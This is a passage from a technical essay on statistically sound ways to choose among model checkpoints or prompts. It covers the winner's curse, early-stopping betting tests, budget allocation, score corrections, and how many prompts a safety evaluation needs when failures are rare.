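McNemar's test applies the same standard whether most candidates are improvements or most are harmful. A Bayesian rule takes that background into account. It starts from the average true gain of the candidates, μ, which is negative if most are harmful, and from their real spread, s. If e is the standard error of the paired difference, then

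expected true gain = μ + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (measured gain − μ).

This is the shrinkage that describes the winner's curse, with the average candidate as the starting point. The rule accepts the candidate if its expected true gain is positive, which happens when

measured gain > −μ × e² / s².

Suppose candidates are on average 2 points worse than the incumbent, with a real spread of 2 points. On 200 items with 20% disagreement, e² is 10, so the candidate must score at least 5 points higher. On 800 items the threshold falls to 1.25 points, about half what a 5% test would require. If the real spread is only 1 point, the threshold on 200 items rises to 20 points, because such a large measured gain would almost certainly be noise. When the average candidate is as good as the incumbent, the threshold is zero and greedy acceptance is the best rule for a single decision.

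The formula assumes that each candidate's noise is independent. Hu and Tang's full version also allows for the noise that all candidates share through the incumbent, and it never accepts a candidate that scored lower than the incumbent. Finding μ and s is harder. Hu and Tang estimated both from pilot runs in which they scored every rewritten instruction on a large held-out set. For the smaller Qwen model on TREC, the first rewrites were 5.6 points better on average and later ones were 9.4 points worse, so the rule needed different values for the first round.

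When the pilot came from a different model on the same task, the rule still avoided the losses that greedy acceptance caused on small sets, and it did at least as well as McNemar's test. With a pilot from a different task, it avoided those losses but was no better than McNemar's test. A developer training checkpoints would likewise need similar earlier runs to use as a pilot.

### PACE, a test that can stop early

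McNemar's test requires the developer to decide in advance how many items to use. If the developer checks the p-value after every disagreement and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, an equally good candidate gets many chances to pass. About 8% of such candidates would pass within the first 13 disagreements, and the share keeps growing as testing continues.

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test that a developer can check after every item. It treats each disagreement as a bet on the candidate:

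1. Wealth starts at 1.
2. A win multiplies it by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. Ties leave it alone.
3. If wealth reaches 20, the developer accepts the candidate and stops.
4. If the items run out first, the incumbent stays.

Wealth reaches 17.1 after seven straight wins and 25.6 after eight, so the candidate needs at least eight wins to be accepted. With one loss it needs ten wins, and with two it needs eleven.

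Stopping early is allowed because it can't raise expected wealth when the checkpoints are equally good. Each bet then multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, which averages to 1, so expected wealth stays at 1 however the developer decides when to stop. If a share p of such tests reached 20 and stopped there, they would contribute at least 20p to that average, so p can't exceed 1/20, or 5%. The same limit holds for a worse candidate, because its bets lose on average. The general form of this argument is Ville's inequality, which *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing* (2026) uses to prove the same kind of guarantee.

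The guarantee covers one candidate at a time. If a loop tests 100 candidates that are no better than the incumbent, it may accept up to five of them on average. Like McNemar's test, PACE no longer keeps its nominal error rate if the developer first picks the best of K candidates on the same items or reuses the items in later rounds. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the test will accept a real improvement.

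That last omission matters for checkpoints. With multipliers of 1.5 and 0.5, one loss cancels about 1.7 wins, so wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. If two checkpoints disagree on 20% of items, that means a true gain of more than 5.2 points, and PACE will usually miss a smaller improvement even with unlimited items. Smaller bets fix this. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) states that any betting strategy is valid as long as each bet depends only on earlier outcomes. With multipliers of 1.15 and 0.85, a candidate that is 3 points better would typically reach a wealth of 20 after about 1,300 items.

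### The PACE experiments

ZayxShawn tested the method on small Qwen2.5 models while another language model repeatedly edited their prompts. Each loop had 40 selection items, and a separate set of 120 was used to check the decisions afterwards. In the controlled runs, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it produced one large, known improvement. The table shows results on grade-school mathematics, averaged over five seeds. An acceptance counts as false if accuracy on the 120 items didn't rise.

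| Model and rule | Changes accepted per run | False acceptances | Real gain, points (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 (3) |
| 1.5B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 (4) |
| 3B, greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 (30) |
| 3B, PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 (4) |

PACE found the real improvement every time and accepted nothing else. But zero false acceptances out of five for each model is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%, and ZayxShawn says the 20-point difference between the 3B averages is within the variation between seeds. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did equally well, so these runs are better evidence for testing in general than for early stopping. Early stopping did use about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

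An improvement of more than 50 points is also very easy to detect. When ZayxShawn planted a milder bad instruction, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained all 18, though 17% of the greedy acceptances were false. A version that corrected for multiple tests across rounds did much worse, and at a 1% level it missed the 57-point improvement completely.

In a second set of runs, no large improvement was available and the models sampled their answers at random. Greedy acceptance adopted between 13 and 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.0 over three seeds. PACE accepted less than one change per run and kept accuracy near its starting level.

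### Fewer false acceptances without a better model

Hu and Tang compared the rules in two ways, first by replaying single decisions on fresh items. The table gives the average change in held-out accuracy per decision, in points.

| Rule | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| PACE | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Select-then-confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 |
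| Bayesian rule | +0.28 | +0.66 |

With 16 items, every alternative beat greedy acceptance. The Bayesian rule did best, mostly because it accepted changes in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. The changes it accepted were harmful about as often as those the greedy rule accepted. With 128 items, the rules differed little.

The second, the pre-registered study, tested four of the rules over complete runs with reused items. The table shows the results with 16 items.

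| Rule | Real gain, TREC 1.5B | TREC 7B | Banking77 | GSM8K | Harmful acceptances, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 19 of 69 |
| McNemar's test at 5% | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 of 3 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 | 5 of 31 |
| Bayesian rule | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 15 of 50 |

Averaged over the four settings, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance (standard error 1.1) and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below (standard error 1.2). Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, but the 95% interval for the Bayesian rule runs from −4.3 to +0.1, so any benefit over greedy acceptance is probably very small. Its worst result was on GSM8K, where the estimates of μ and s came from a single pilot run. McNemar's test led to no harmful acceptances, but it lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of real gain on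 the two TREC settings.

The number of false acceptances doesn't measure how much improvement a rule missed. Suppose greedy acceptance adopts six changes that each add 3 points and four that each subtract 2, for a total gain of 10. A strict rule that adopts only two of the good changes makes no false acceptances but gains only 6. McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 32 runs because a 16-item set rarely produces five more wins than losses.

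A false acceptance may also do no damage. Under ZayxShawn's definition, accepting a change that leaves accuracy the same counts as false, and the 3B model in the second set of runs lost nothing even though all of its greedy acceptances were false. Reusing items also makes greedy acceptance stricter, because an incumbent with a lucky score is hard to beat on the same items (lock-in). The replayed decisions used fresh items and so lacked this protection, which meant a stricter rule could help more.

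The comparison changes when the number of items increases to 64. McNemar's test then gained an average of 7.7 points over the four settings, while greedy acceptance gained 9.3. On GSM8K, McNemar's test did better, gaining 2.7 points while greedy acceptance lost 1.1, but no method gained much there.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report a far more favorable result. Their rule accepts a change only if it passes a version of McNemar's test and breaks no more than a set share of previously solved items. They used it on agents that edit their own written instructions, with four language models and five benchmarks. It had the highest final score in all 20 combinations, beating greedy acceptance by 8.7 points on average. A simpler version that gave losses extra weight but had no significance test gained 6.2 of those points, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the test. The scores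 have no error bars, and the researchers tuned the rule's three thresholds on held-out data. Whole runs varied so much with the seed in Hu and Tang's study that this result needs repeating.

The comparison by Gao and colleagues falls between the two. Their rule, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted updates that are seriously worse, rather than the chance of any mistake. It gives each test part of an error budget, and each acceptance makes the threshold for later tests more lenient. Across six combinations of task and model, the average final gain was 24.8 points for TRUST, 23.6 for greedy acceptance and 22.4 for PACE. Judging by the published standard errors, TRUST's 1.2-point advantage over greedy acceptance has a standard error of about 0.9, so it could easily be luck.

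The rules differed much more in how steadily the agents improved. Under greedy acceptance, 46% of accepted updates failed to improve the test score, and the largest fall from an earlier peak averaged 5.0 points. Under TRUST, the figures were 3% and 0.05 points. This is an advantage if every accepted version goes straight to users, but the formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With Gao and colleagues' settings, it allows up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to be worse by 10 points or more. It also relies on an assumed limit to the bias from reused items, and they leave open how to estimate that limit.

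All these experiments selected prompts or other text around a fixed model. The error rates carry over to checkpoints because they depend only on wins and losses, but the final gains may differ because they depend on how many candidates are harmful and how large the improvements are. A developer who keeps the old weights can undo a false acceptance, so greedy acceptance is less risky during development than when replacing a model that people already use.

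### Many candidates and one budget

A developer choosing among 16 saved checkpoints may have no current choice that the others must beat. The aim is then to find the best checkpoint with a fixed number of evaluations. Dividing the evaluations equally wastes many of them on checkpoints that are clearly behind.

Successive halving scores all the candidates on a few items, drops the worse half, and scores the rest on more items. With 3,200 evaluations, a developer could score all 16 checkpoints on 200 items each or use the following schedule.

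| Round | Checkpoints left | New items for each | Total items for each | Evaluations used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 50 | 50 | 800 |
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 150 | 800 |
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 350 | 800 |
| 4 | 2 | 400 | 750 | 800 |

The two finalists have 750 items each. If they disagree on 20% of items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.6 points, compared with 3.2 if every checkpoint had 200 items. The risk is that the best checkpoint drops out in the first round, which has about a one-in-five chance of happening if the real spread is 2 points and the bottom half is cut after 50 items. Even so, by a rough calculation, the winner's real lead over the group averages about 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 under equal allocation.

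Racing also drops candidates along the way, but it removes each one as soon as a test shows that it is worse than the leader. All the checkpoints answer the same items. A checkpoint that is 20 points behind will usually be gone within about 50 items, while one that is 2 points behind needs about 1,350 before the expected gap reaches the threshold of a one-sided 5% test. If the candidates are nearly equal, racing eliminates almost none of them before the budget runs out, but then the choice among the survivors matters little. Because the developer checks the results repeatedly, an ordinary test would remove too many good checkpoints. A betting test like PACE's, with small bets, avoids this.

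Optimal computing budget allocation removes nobody. After a first round, it assigns further items to each checkpoint behind the leader in proportion to

(noise in one result / gap to the leader)².

If three equally noisy checkpoints trail the leader by 1, 2 and 4 points, they receive items in the ratio 16:4:1. The leader takes part in every comparison, so it receives the square root of the sum of the others' squared shares, here about 16.5. The leader and its closest rival therefore get almost 90% of the budget. The program updates the gaps as results come in, because early estimates are noisy. Otherwise, a good checkpoint with an unlucky start can look far behind and receive too few items to recover. The formula assumes independent noise, so it fits less well when all checkpoints share the same items.

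### Recent uses

*Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) uses successive halving to choose among adapters, small sets of added weights that specialize a language model. This is similar to choosing among checkpoints. In 100 simulated selections per budget, with up to 200 validation items per task, halving matched the test performance of equal allocation with far fewer evaluations. The researchers gave every adapter a fixed number of items in the first few rounds, which reduces the risk of an early mistake.

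Other methods treat the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly decides which model to evaluate next. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) uses patterns in the results so far to predict how each model would do on items it hasn't answered, then corrects the predictions to keep the estimates unbiased. With up to 2,200 models to choose from, the method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard bandit algorithm to find the best one 95% of the time. The best model was harder to identify when the top two were close, as the top two checkpoints often are, although choosing the wrong one then makes little difference.

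If correct answers are expensive to obtain, a developer can also reduce labeling by choosing which items to label. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) starts with the items the models disagree on most. On 23 datasets, it found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative method. *Which LLM to pick?* (2026) does the same when items arrive one at a time, and reports savings of up to 72%.

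Self-improving agents use staged evaluation too. Hu and Tang note that the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents that modify their own code, tests new versions on progressively larger sets of tasks. GEPA tries a new prompt on a small batch before scoring it on the full validation set. Both use fewer evaluations on obvious failures, but choosing among the remaining candidates still requires an ordinary noisy comparison.

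In *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, Xu, Li and Salas (2026) tested a staged method on real checkpoints of a model that answers questions about images. A language model first scored each checkpoint's answers separately, which removed the clearly worse checkpoints. It then ranked the answers of four to six checkpoints side by side and compared the closest rivals in pairs. People checked the cases that remained uncertain.

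The researchers repeated the ranking on random subsets of 500 to 800 items, drawn from about 2,400. They report that the top choice's consistency was 0.38 with separate scores, 0.82 with side-by-side ranking and 0.89 with the final pairwise comparisons. Removing images whose text was unreadable cut the share of pairs that changed order between subsets from 32.5% to 11.2%.

Consistency is weaker evidence than accuracy on new items. The subsets overlapped and came from the same pool, so their rankings would agree more than rankings from separate samples. A grader that always preferred longer answers would also be very consistent. The side-by-side rankings probably contain less noise, but the study doesn't show how often they picked the checkpoint with the highest true merit.

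## Estimating how good the chosen checkpoint really is

Because of the winner's curse, the chosen checkpoint's score tends to overstate its true merit. The most direct way to get a better estimate is to score the checkpoint again on held-out items. If there are none to spare, several statistical corrections can remove part of the upward bias.

### One test on unused items

The developer first freezes everything that affects the result, including the weights, prompt, temperature and grader, and then runs the checkpoint on the held-out items. Its score is unbiased whether the developer chose among four candidates or 400, because the held-out items played no part in the choice.

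Held-out items need to differ from the selection items in content, not just in ID number. Hu and Tang separated theirs by ID, but later found that 12 questions in the TREC held-out set also appeared word for word in the pool that supplied the selection items. Removing those questions didn't change the conclusions.

A held-out score is no longer unbiased if the developer uses it to choose again. Suppose the winner does badly on 500 held-out items, so the developer tests the runner-up on them too and keeps whichever scores higher. The held-out set has now become a selection set. If the two checkpoints are equally good and disagree on 20% of the items, the higher score will be too high by 0.8 points on average. If the developer compares ten such checkpoints, the best score will be too high by about 2.2 points on average. A developer who has to choose again needs another unused set for the final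 test.

### How many items a small gain needs

Developers usually want to know how much better the new checkpoint is than the old one, which calls for a paired comparison on the held-out items. The table shows how many items are needed for the 95% interval around the measured gain to exclude zero, at two rates of disagreement between the checkpoints.

| True gain, points | 10% disagreement: items for a 50% chance | 10% disagreement: items for an 80% chance | 20% disagreement: items for a 50% chance | 20% disagreement: items for an 80% chance |
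|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 960 | 1,960 | 1,920 | 3,920 |
| 3 | 430 | 870 | 850 | 1,740 |
| 5 | 150 | 310 | 310 | 630 |

Detecting a gain of 5 points takes a few hundred items, and detecting one of 2 points can take thousands. A model that has trained for a long time will probably disagree with its starting point more often than two neighbouring checkpoints disagree with each other, so the 20% columns may be safer to use.

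### A small audit

Hu and Tang tested how well a smaller held-out set estimates the gain from the loops in which language models rewrote their own instructions. These loops selected prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for checkpoints. After 19 rounds, Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on a few items the loop had never used, and compared the measured gain with the gain on 300 other held-out items. The table gives each estimate's root-mean-square error in points, a measure of typical error that counts both bias and noise.

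| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Loops with 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the selection set | 0 | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Same, with shrinkage | 0 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Audit with 16 items | 32 | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| Audit with 64 items | 128 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Audit with 128 items | 256 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

In loops with 16 selection items, the reported gain was 10.8 points too high on average. An audit with 64 items removed this bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. It used 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that the loop could use. Noise in the 300-item reference probably contributes about 2.4 points of the remaining error, which would put the audit's own error at about 5.2 points (independent errors add in quadrature). That is nearly as large as the average real gain in these loops, 6.2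 points, so an audit of this size can detect a badly inflated result but can't measure a small gain.

With 256 selection items, the same 64-item audit was less accurate than the score it was meant to check. The reported gain was only 1.8 points too high on average, and a score from 64 items is much noisier than one from 256. A noisy unbiased estimate can easily be less accurate than a slightly biased one, so a developer who has used a large selection set needs a held-out set of similar size to improve on the selection score.

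### Shrinking the winning score

Without fresh items, a developer can move the winning score towards the checkpoints' average in proportion to the score's unreliability. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes when the average and the reliability are estimated from the scores themselves.

This calculation assumes that true merits follow a bell curve. Tweedie's formula, which Bradley Efron applied to selection bias in a 2011 article, drops that assumption and requires only that the noise be normal:

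expected merit = score + e² × slope of log f at that score,

where e is the standard error and f is the density of scores, meaning how thickly the candidates' scores are packed at each value. If scores become rare quickly above the average, the slope is steeply negative and the formula subtracts a lot. If a second cluster of good checkpoints surrounds the winner, the slope is close to zero and the score hardly changes. When f is a bell curve with variance s² + e², the slope is −(score − average)/(s² + e²), and the formula gives the ordinary shrinkage again.

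The slope is hard to estimate because the winner is at the edge of the group, where there are fewest scores, and 16 checkpoints give almost no information about the shape of the curve there. With so few candidates, it is usually more practical to assume a bell curve, once the developer has removed any broken checkpoints.

Shrinkage can also correct too little when the group is too varied. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 leaderboards like the one for SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair tasks, with 173 models of known true merit. The top score was too high by 1.41 points on average, and their version of empirical Bayes removed only 22% of that, probably because the models differed widely overall, which made the scores look very reliable, even though the few at the top were close together. A developer who includes early, half-trained checkpoints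 in the group could get the same result.

In a loop that reuses its items, shrinkage also misses any luck that all the candidates in a batch share, because it compares them only with one another. Hu and Tang shrank each accepted candidate's lead over its batch, which cut the average bias of the reported gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. But in loops with greedy acceptance, the average error within a single setting still ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. The correction removed too much on TREC, where the first rewrites were large real improvements, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K.

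### Allowing for the fact that it won

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, developed an approach that needs no assumption about how the candidates' merits vary. Suppose checkpoint A scored 57% and the runner-up, B, scored 55%. If A had scored below 55%, it would have lost, and nobody would be estimating its merit as the winner. With B's score fixed, A's winning scores therefore follow a bell curve with everything below 55% cut off. The estimate is the merit at which A's actual score would be the median of that curve, so that

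chance of scoring above 57% = ½ × chance of scoring above 55%.

If the noise is normal and independent, this estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low when A wins. The table shows how far the estimate falls below the winning score with 200 items and accuracy near 50%.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up, points | Reduction, points |
|---|---|
| 10 | less than 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 3 |
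| 1 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 17 |

The method sensibly leaves a clear winner's score almost unchanged. But if A wins by a single item out of 200, its estimated merit falls from 57% to about 40%. This is because a much weaker checkpoint would rarely beat 55%, and its rare wins would usually be narrow. A's narrow win therefore counts as evidence that A is much weaker than its score, even if all the other candidates scored about 50%. Checkpoints from one run often have nearly equal scores, so the method is least useful where developers would most need it.

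It also depends on the exact selection rule. Xu and colleagues point out that each selection procedure needs its own derivation. The calculation above covers "keep the highest score" but not, for example, "keep the highest score unless a later checkpoint is within a point of it".

### Resampling fewer items

A bootstrap estimates how much results would vary with new items by repeatedly resampling the items already available. Xu and colleagues use one to estimate the inflation at each place on a leaderboard:

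1. Draw m of the N items at random, with replacement, and keep every model's result on each item drawn.
2. Rank the models by their scores on this resample.
3. Take the model in first place and subtract its score on the full set from its score on the resample.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, average the differences, and multiply by √(m/N), because scores on a smaller resample are noisier.

The result is the amount to subtract from the top score. The same steps work for lower-ranked checkpoints. Because each item's results stay together, the method accounts for models failing on the same items.

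An ordinary bootstrap sets m equal to N, which fails when checkpoints are nearly tied. Suppose two checkpoints are equally good but one leads on the real items by luck. Every resample comes from those items, so the same checkpoint wins most of the time. Luck therefore has less influence on which checkpoint wins than it had in the original comparison, and the bootstrap underestimates the inflation. With a smaller m, each resample is noisy enough to outweigh the lead, and each checkpoint wins about half the time.

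For two equally good checkpoints with independent normal noise, the average correction is 1/√(1 + m/N) of the real inflation, where N is the number of test items and m is the number drawn in each resample. The ordinary bootstrap sets m = N, so it corrects 71%. Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9 by default, which is 268 items out of 500 and raises the share to 81%. Using 41 items would raise it to 96%.

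But a small resample also makes real differences look like ties. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with a true gap of 10 points on 500 items. The better model almost always wins in this setup, so the real inflation is below 0.01 points, but the correction still subtracted 0.18 points with resamples of 268 items and 0.82 with resamples of 41. Their proof that the method removes most of the bias assumes that the items are drawn independently and that the models fall into groups of exact equals with clear gaps between the groups. The differences between real checkpoints are usually somewhere between zero and a clear gap.

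### What happened to the leaders of SWE-bench Verified

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. On the February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, two systems shared first place at 79.2%. The correction lowered both to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction.

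The resamples also show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in about 30% and 29% of them, and the third-place system in about 26%. Xu and colleagues gave each system a range of plausible ranks that covered at least 80% of its results, and grouped systems whose ranges shared a rank. The leading group contained 13 of the 173 systems.

The size of the leading group depends on the method. A range covering 99% of the results puts 29 systems in the group. The tasks come from only 12 code repositories, and letting all the tasks from one repository vary together shrank the group to four. The estimated inflation hardly changed.

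To test the corrections, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the size of the error in the top score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73. This mostly measures bias, because random errors in opposite directions cancel across a benchmark's splits. Some benchmarks had larger errors than this average. After correction, the top score was still 3.2 points too high on a 50-task test of instruction following, and 1.6 points too low on a customer-service test of the same size.

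The simulated leaderboards allow a fuller comparison because the true merits are known.

| Correction to the top score | Remaining bias, points | Root-mean-square error, points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Reduced-size bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Repeated splitting measures how far the winner's score drops from one random half of the items to the other, scales that drop down for the full set, and subtracts it from the winner's score. This removed nearly all the bias but was slightly noisier than the reduced-size bootstrap. All the errors remained above 1.5 points because reanalyzing the same results cannot remove ordinary sampling noise.

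The adjustment also applies to a rank rather than a particular model. It estimates how overrated the first-placed model would be, on average, over many such benchmarks. Either leader's true merit on SWE-bench Verified could still be above 79.2%. A developer can therefore use the adjustment to lower expectations for a chosen checkpoint, but shouldn't use adjusted scores to pick a different one.

Checkpoints from a single run may be more evenly matched than the entries on a public leaderboard, which affects the best choice of m. In simulations with 100 equally good models, the default m produced errors about 50% larger than the best m, which was much smaller than the default. When the models differed slightly, the default's error was within 8% of the best. These corrections don't address repeated tuning on the same items or test items that have leaked into the training data, so a checkpoint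 that benefited from either needs a fresh test.

### SIREN and the average of a shortlist

Zhang and colleagues designed SIREN, the reporting method in their study of tuned prompts on MMLU-Pro, to estimate a different quantity, which is how well a tuning procedure does once it has produced a shortlist. The method needs a pool of items that the tuning never used. Their candidates were prompts and small programs, but it would work the same way for a shortlist of checkpoints.

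The shortlist stays frozen while SIREN repeats these steps, ten times in the main experiments:

1. It splits the pool at random into a scoring half and an evaluation half.
2. It scores every candidate on the first half and gives each a weight proportional to exp(score/τ), where the score lies between 0 and 1 and τ is a setting.
3. It scores the candidates on the second half and takes the weighted average.

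The final estimate is the average over the splits. A form of bootstrap then produces a confidence interval that accounts for how each item can affect both the weights and the evaluation.

The weights determine what SIREN estimates. Zhang and colleagues set τ to 1, so a candidate that scores 60% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 50%. SIREN therefore estimates the expected score of a candidate picked almost at random from the shortlist, which will usually be lower than the best candidate's merit. A much smaller τ would concentrate the weight on the top scorer, but the method's guarantees require weights that change smoothly. In simulations of close contests, the intervals contained the true value 89.8% of the time when all the weight in each split went to its top scorer, and at least 93.7% with smooth weights.

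In the published comparison, the winner's ordinary score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's target across two subjects and two tuning methods. Only part of that gap is the winner's curse, since a winner really should beat the average of its shortlist. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these gaps mix estimation error with differences between the reporting rules. They also tested picking the top scorer on one half of the items and reporting its score on the other half, which removes the selection luck. The winner's ordinary score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points above that result, and this smaller gap is probably a better indication of the inflation.

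SIREN suits a researcher who wants to compare tuning methods or budgets without depending on one lucky candidate. A developer about to release a particular checkpoint needs to know how good that checkpoint is, and a single held-out test measures this more directly. SIREN also treats the shortlist as fixed, so its interval doesn't account for how the shortlist might have differed if the tuning had been run again.

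### What to report

Hu and Tang recommend publishing a held-out score and its standard error alongside the score used for selection. Readers also need the number of candidates and the selection rule to judge how much luck could have raised the selection score. The count should include every checkpoint the developer scored, even those from abandoned runs, and the developer should state whether the same items guided earlier decisions. A sufficient statement might read: "We scored 16 checkpoints from one run on 200 items and kept the highest, at 57%. On 800 held-out items, used once, it scored 52.0% (standard error 1.8) and beat the previous model by 2.5 points (standard error 1.6)."

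The standard error of the gain has to be calculated from both models' results on each question. *PRAGREST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to understand implied meanings and reported a standard error for every score. On one benchmark, its 8-billion-parameter model improved from 73.4% to 80.5%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.0. If the two scores were independent, the gain of 7.1 points would have a standard error of 4.5 and could easily be luck. The percentages fit a test of 169 questions. If one version was right and the other wrong on 20% of those, the paired standard error would be 3.4, just small enough for the gain to be significant. The standard errors of the separate scores don't show which of these two estimates is closer to the truth.

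A claim about the training recipe needs new training seeds as well, because a held-out test of one checkpoint measures only that checkpoint. Park and colleagues report that the overall pattern of improvement held across three independent training runs. The researcher should repeat the whole process for each new seed, including choosing a checkpoint on the selection set, and then report the held-out scores of all the chosen checkpoints and how much they vary. Competing recipes should get the same number of runs and candidates, because having more candidates can by itself produce a better checkpoint.

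## Selecting for safety when failures are rare

A safety evaluation usually counts failures, such as answering a request that the model should have refused. Well-trained models rarely fail, so a test of a few hundred prompts often finds only one or two failures, or none. Releasing an unsafe checkpoint can harm people, which is worse than the time or capability lost by rejecting a safe one.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that one class of bad behavior appeared in less than one in 10,000 of the completions the company monitored, about as often as in Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. To have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.02%, a company would need about 185,000 completions from each model. It can collect that many from real use, but most tests before release are far smaller.

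### What zero failures means

If a checkpoint fails on a share p of prompts, it gets through n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the p that makes this probability 5%, which is approximately

upper bound = 3 / n.

By the rule of three, if a checkpoint has no failures in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n (the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded). With 300 trials, that bound is about 1%. With one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't mean the risk is zero.

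Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model would pass tests of various sizes with no failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
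| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A test with no failures is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. On 520 prompts, that result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

The amount of evidence needed to release a model depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a model is equally likely to have an unacceptable failure rate or half that rate, and releasing the unacceptable model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A test with no failures then justifies release only if that result is at least 100 times as likely at the lower rate. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

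These figures hold only if the prompts are independent. With 25 variants of each template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

Published results often leave out what a reader would need to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), which audits zero and near-zero results from several developers, warns that a reported 0% without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean exactly zero failures. Repeated attempts at one task also aren't independent trials. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card doesn't say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of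 prompts that lead to harmful responses but not the share of responses that are harmful, which matters more to users.

### Picking a clean record out of twenty

A checkpoint that fails 1% of the time passes 300 prompts cleanly with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If 20 such checkpoints each take the test, at least one of them passes cleanly with probability 1 − 0.951²⁰, or 63%. (The figure would be lower for close neighbours, which tend to fail on the same prompts.) The rule of three no longer holds for a checkpoint that a developer picked because its record was clean. For the best of K checkpoints, a safe version is

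upper bound = (3 + ln K) / n.

With 20 checkpoints, the 3 becomes 6, and no failures on 300 prompts bounds the rate at only 2%.

To get back to 1%, the developer can either test the chosen checkpoint on 300 fresh prompts, where the ordinary rule applies, or test every checkpoint on about 600 prompts from the start. Using a fresh test takes 6,300 responses in total instead of 12,000. But if the chosen checkpoint fails it, the developer has to test another, and each new attempt is another chance for a bad checkpoint to pass.

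The risk of being misled by a clean record also depends on the other candidates. Suppose 19 of the 20 checkpoints fail 1% of the time and one fails 0.1% of the time. With 300 prompts, the 19 worse checkpoints would produce an average of 0.93 clean records and the better one 0.74, so a clean record is more likely to come from a worse checkpoint. With 600 prompts, only about 8% of clean records would come from the worse checkpoints. But the better one would fail at least once 45% of the time, so a developer who insisted on a clean record would often reject it.

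Ranking the checkpoints by failure rate is harder still. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model. Testing the models on the same prompts helps less than it does for capability, because there are so few failures to compare. Even if the safer checkpoint failed only on prompts where the other also failed, the comparison would take more than 1,200 prompts.

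### The most capable checkpoint that passes

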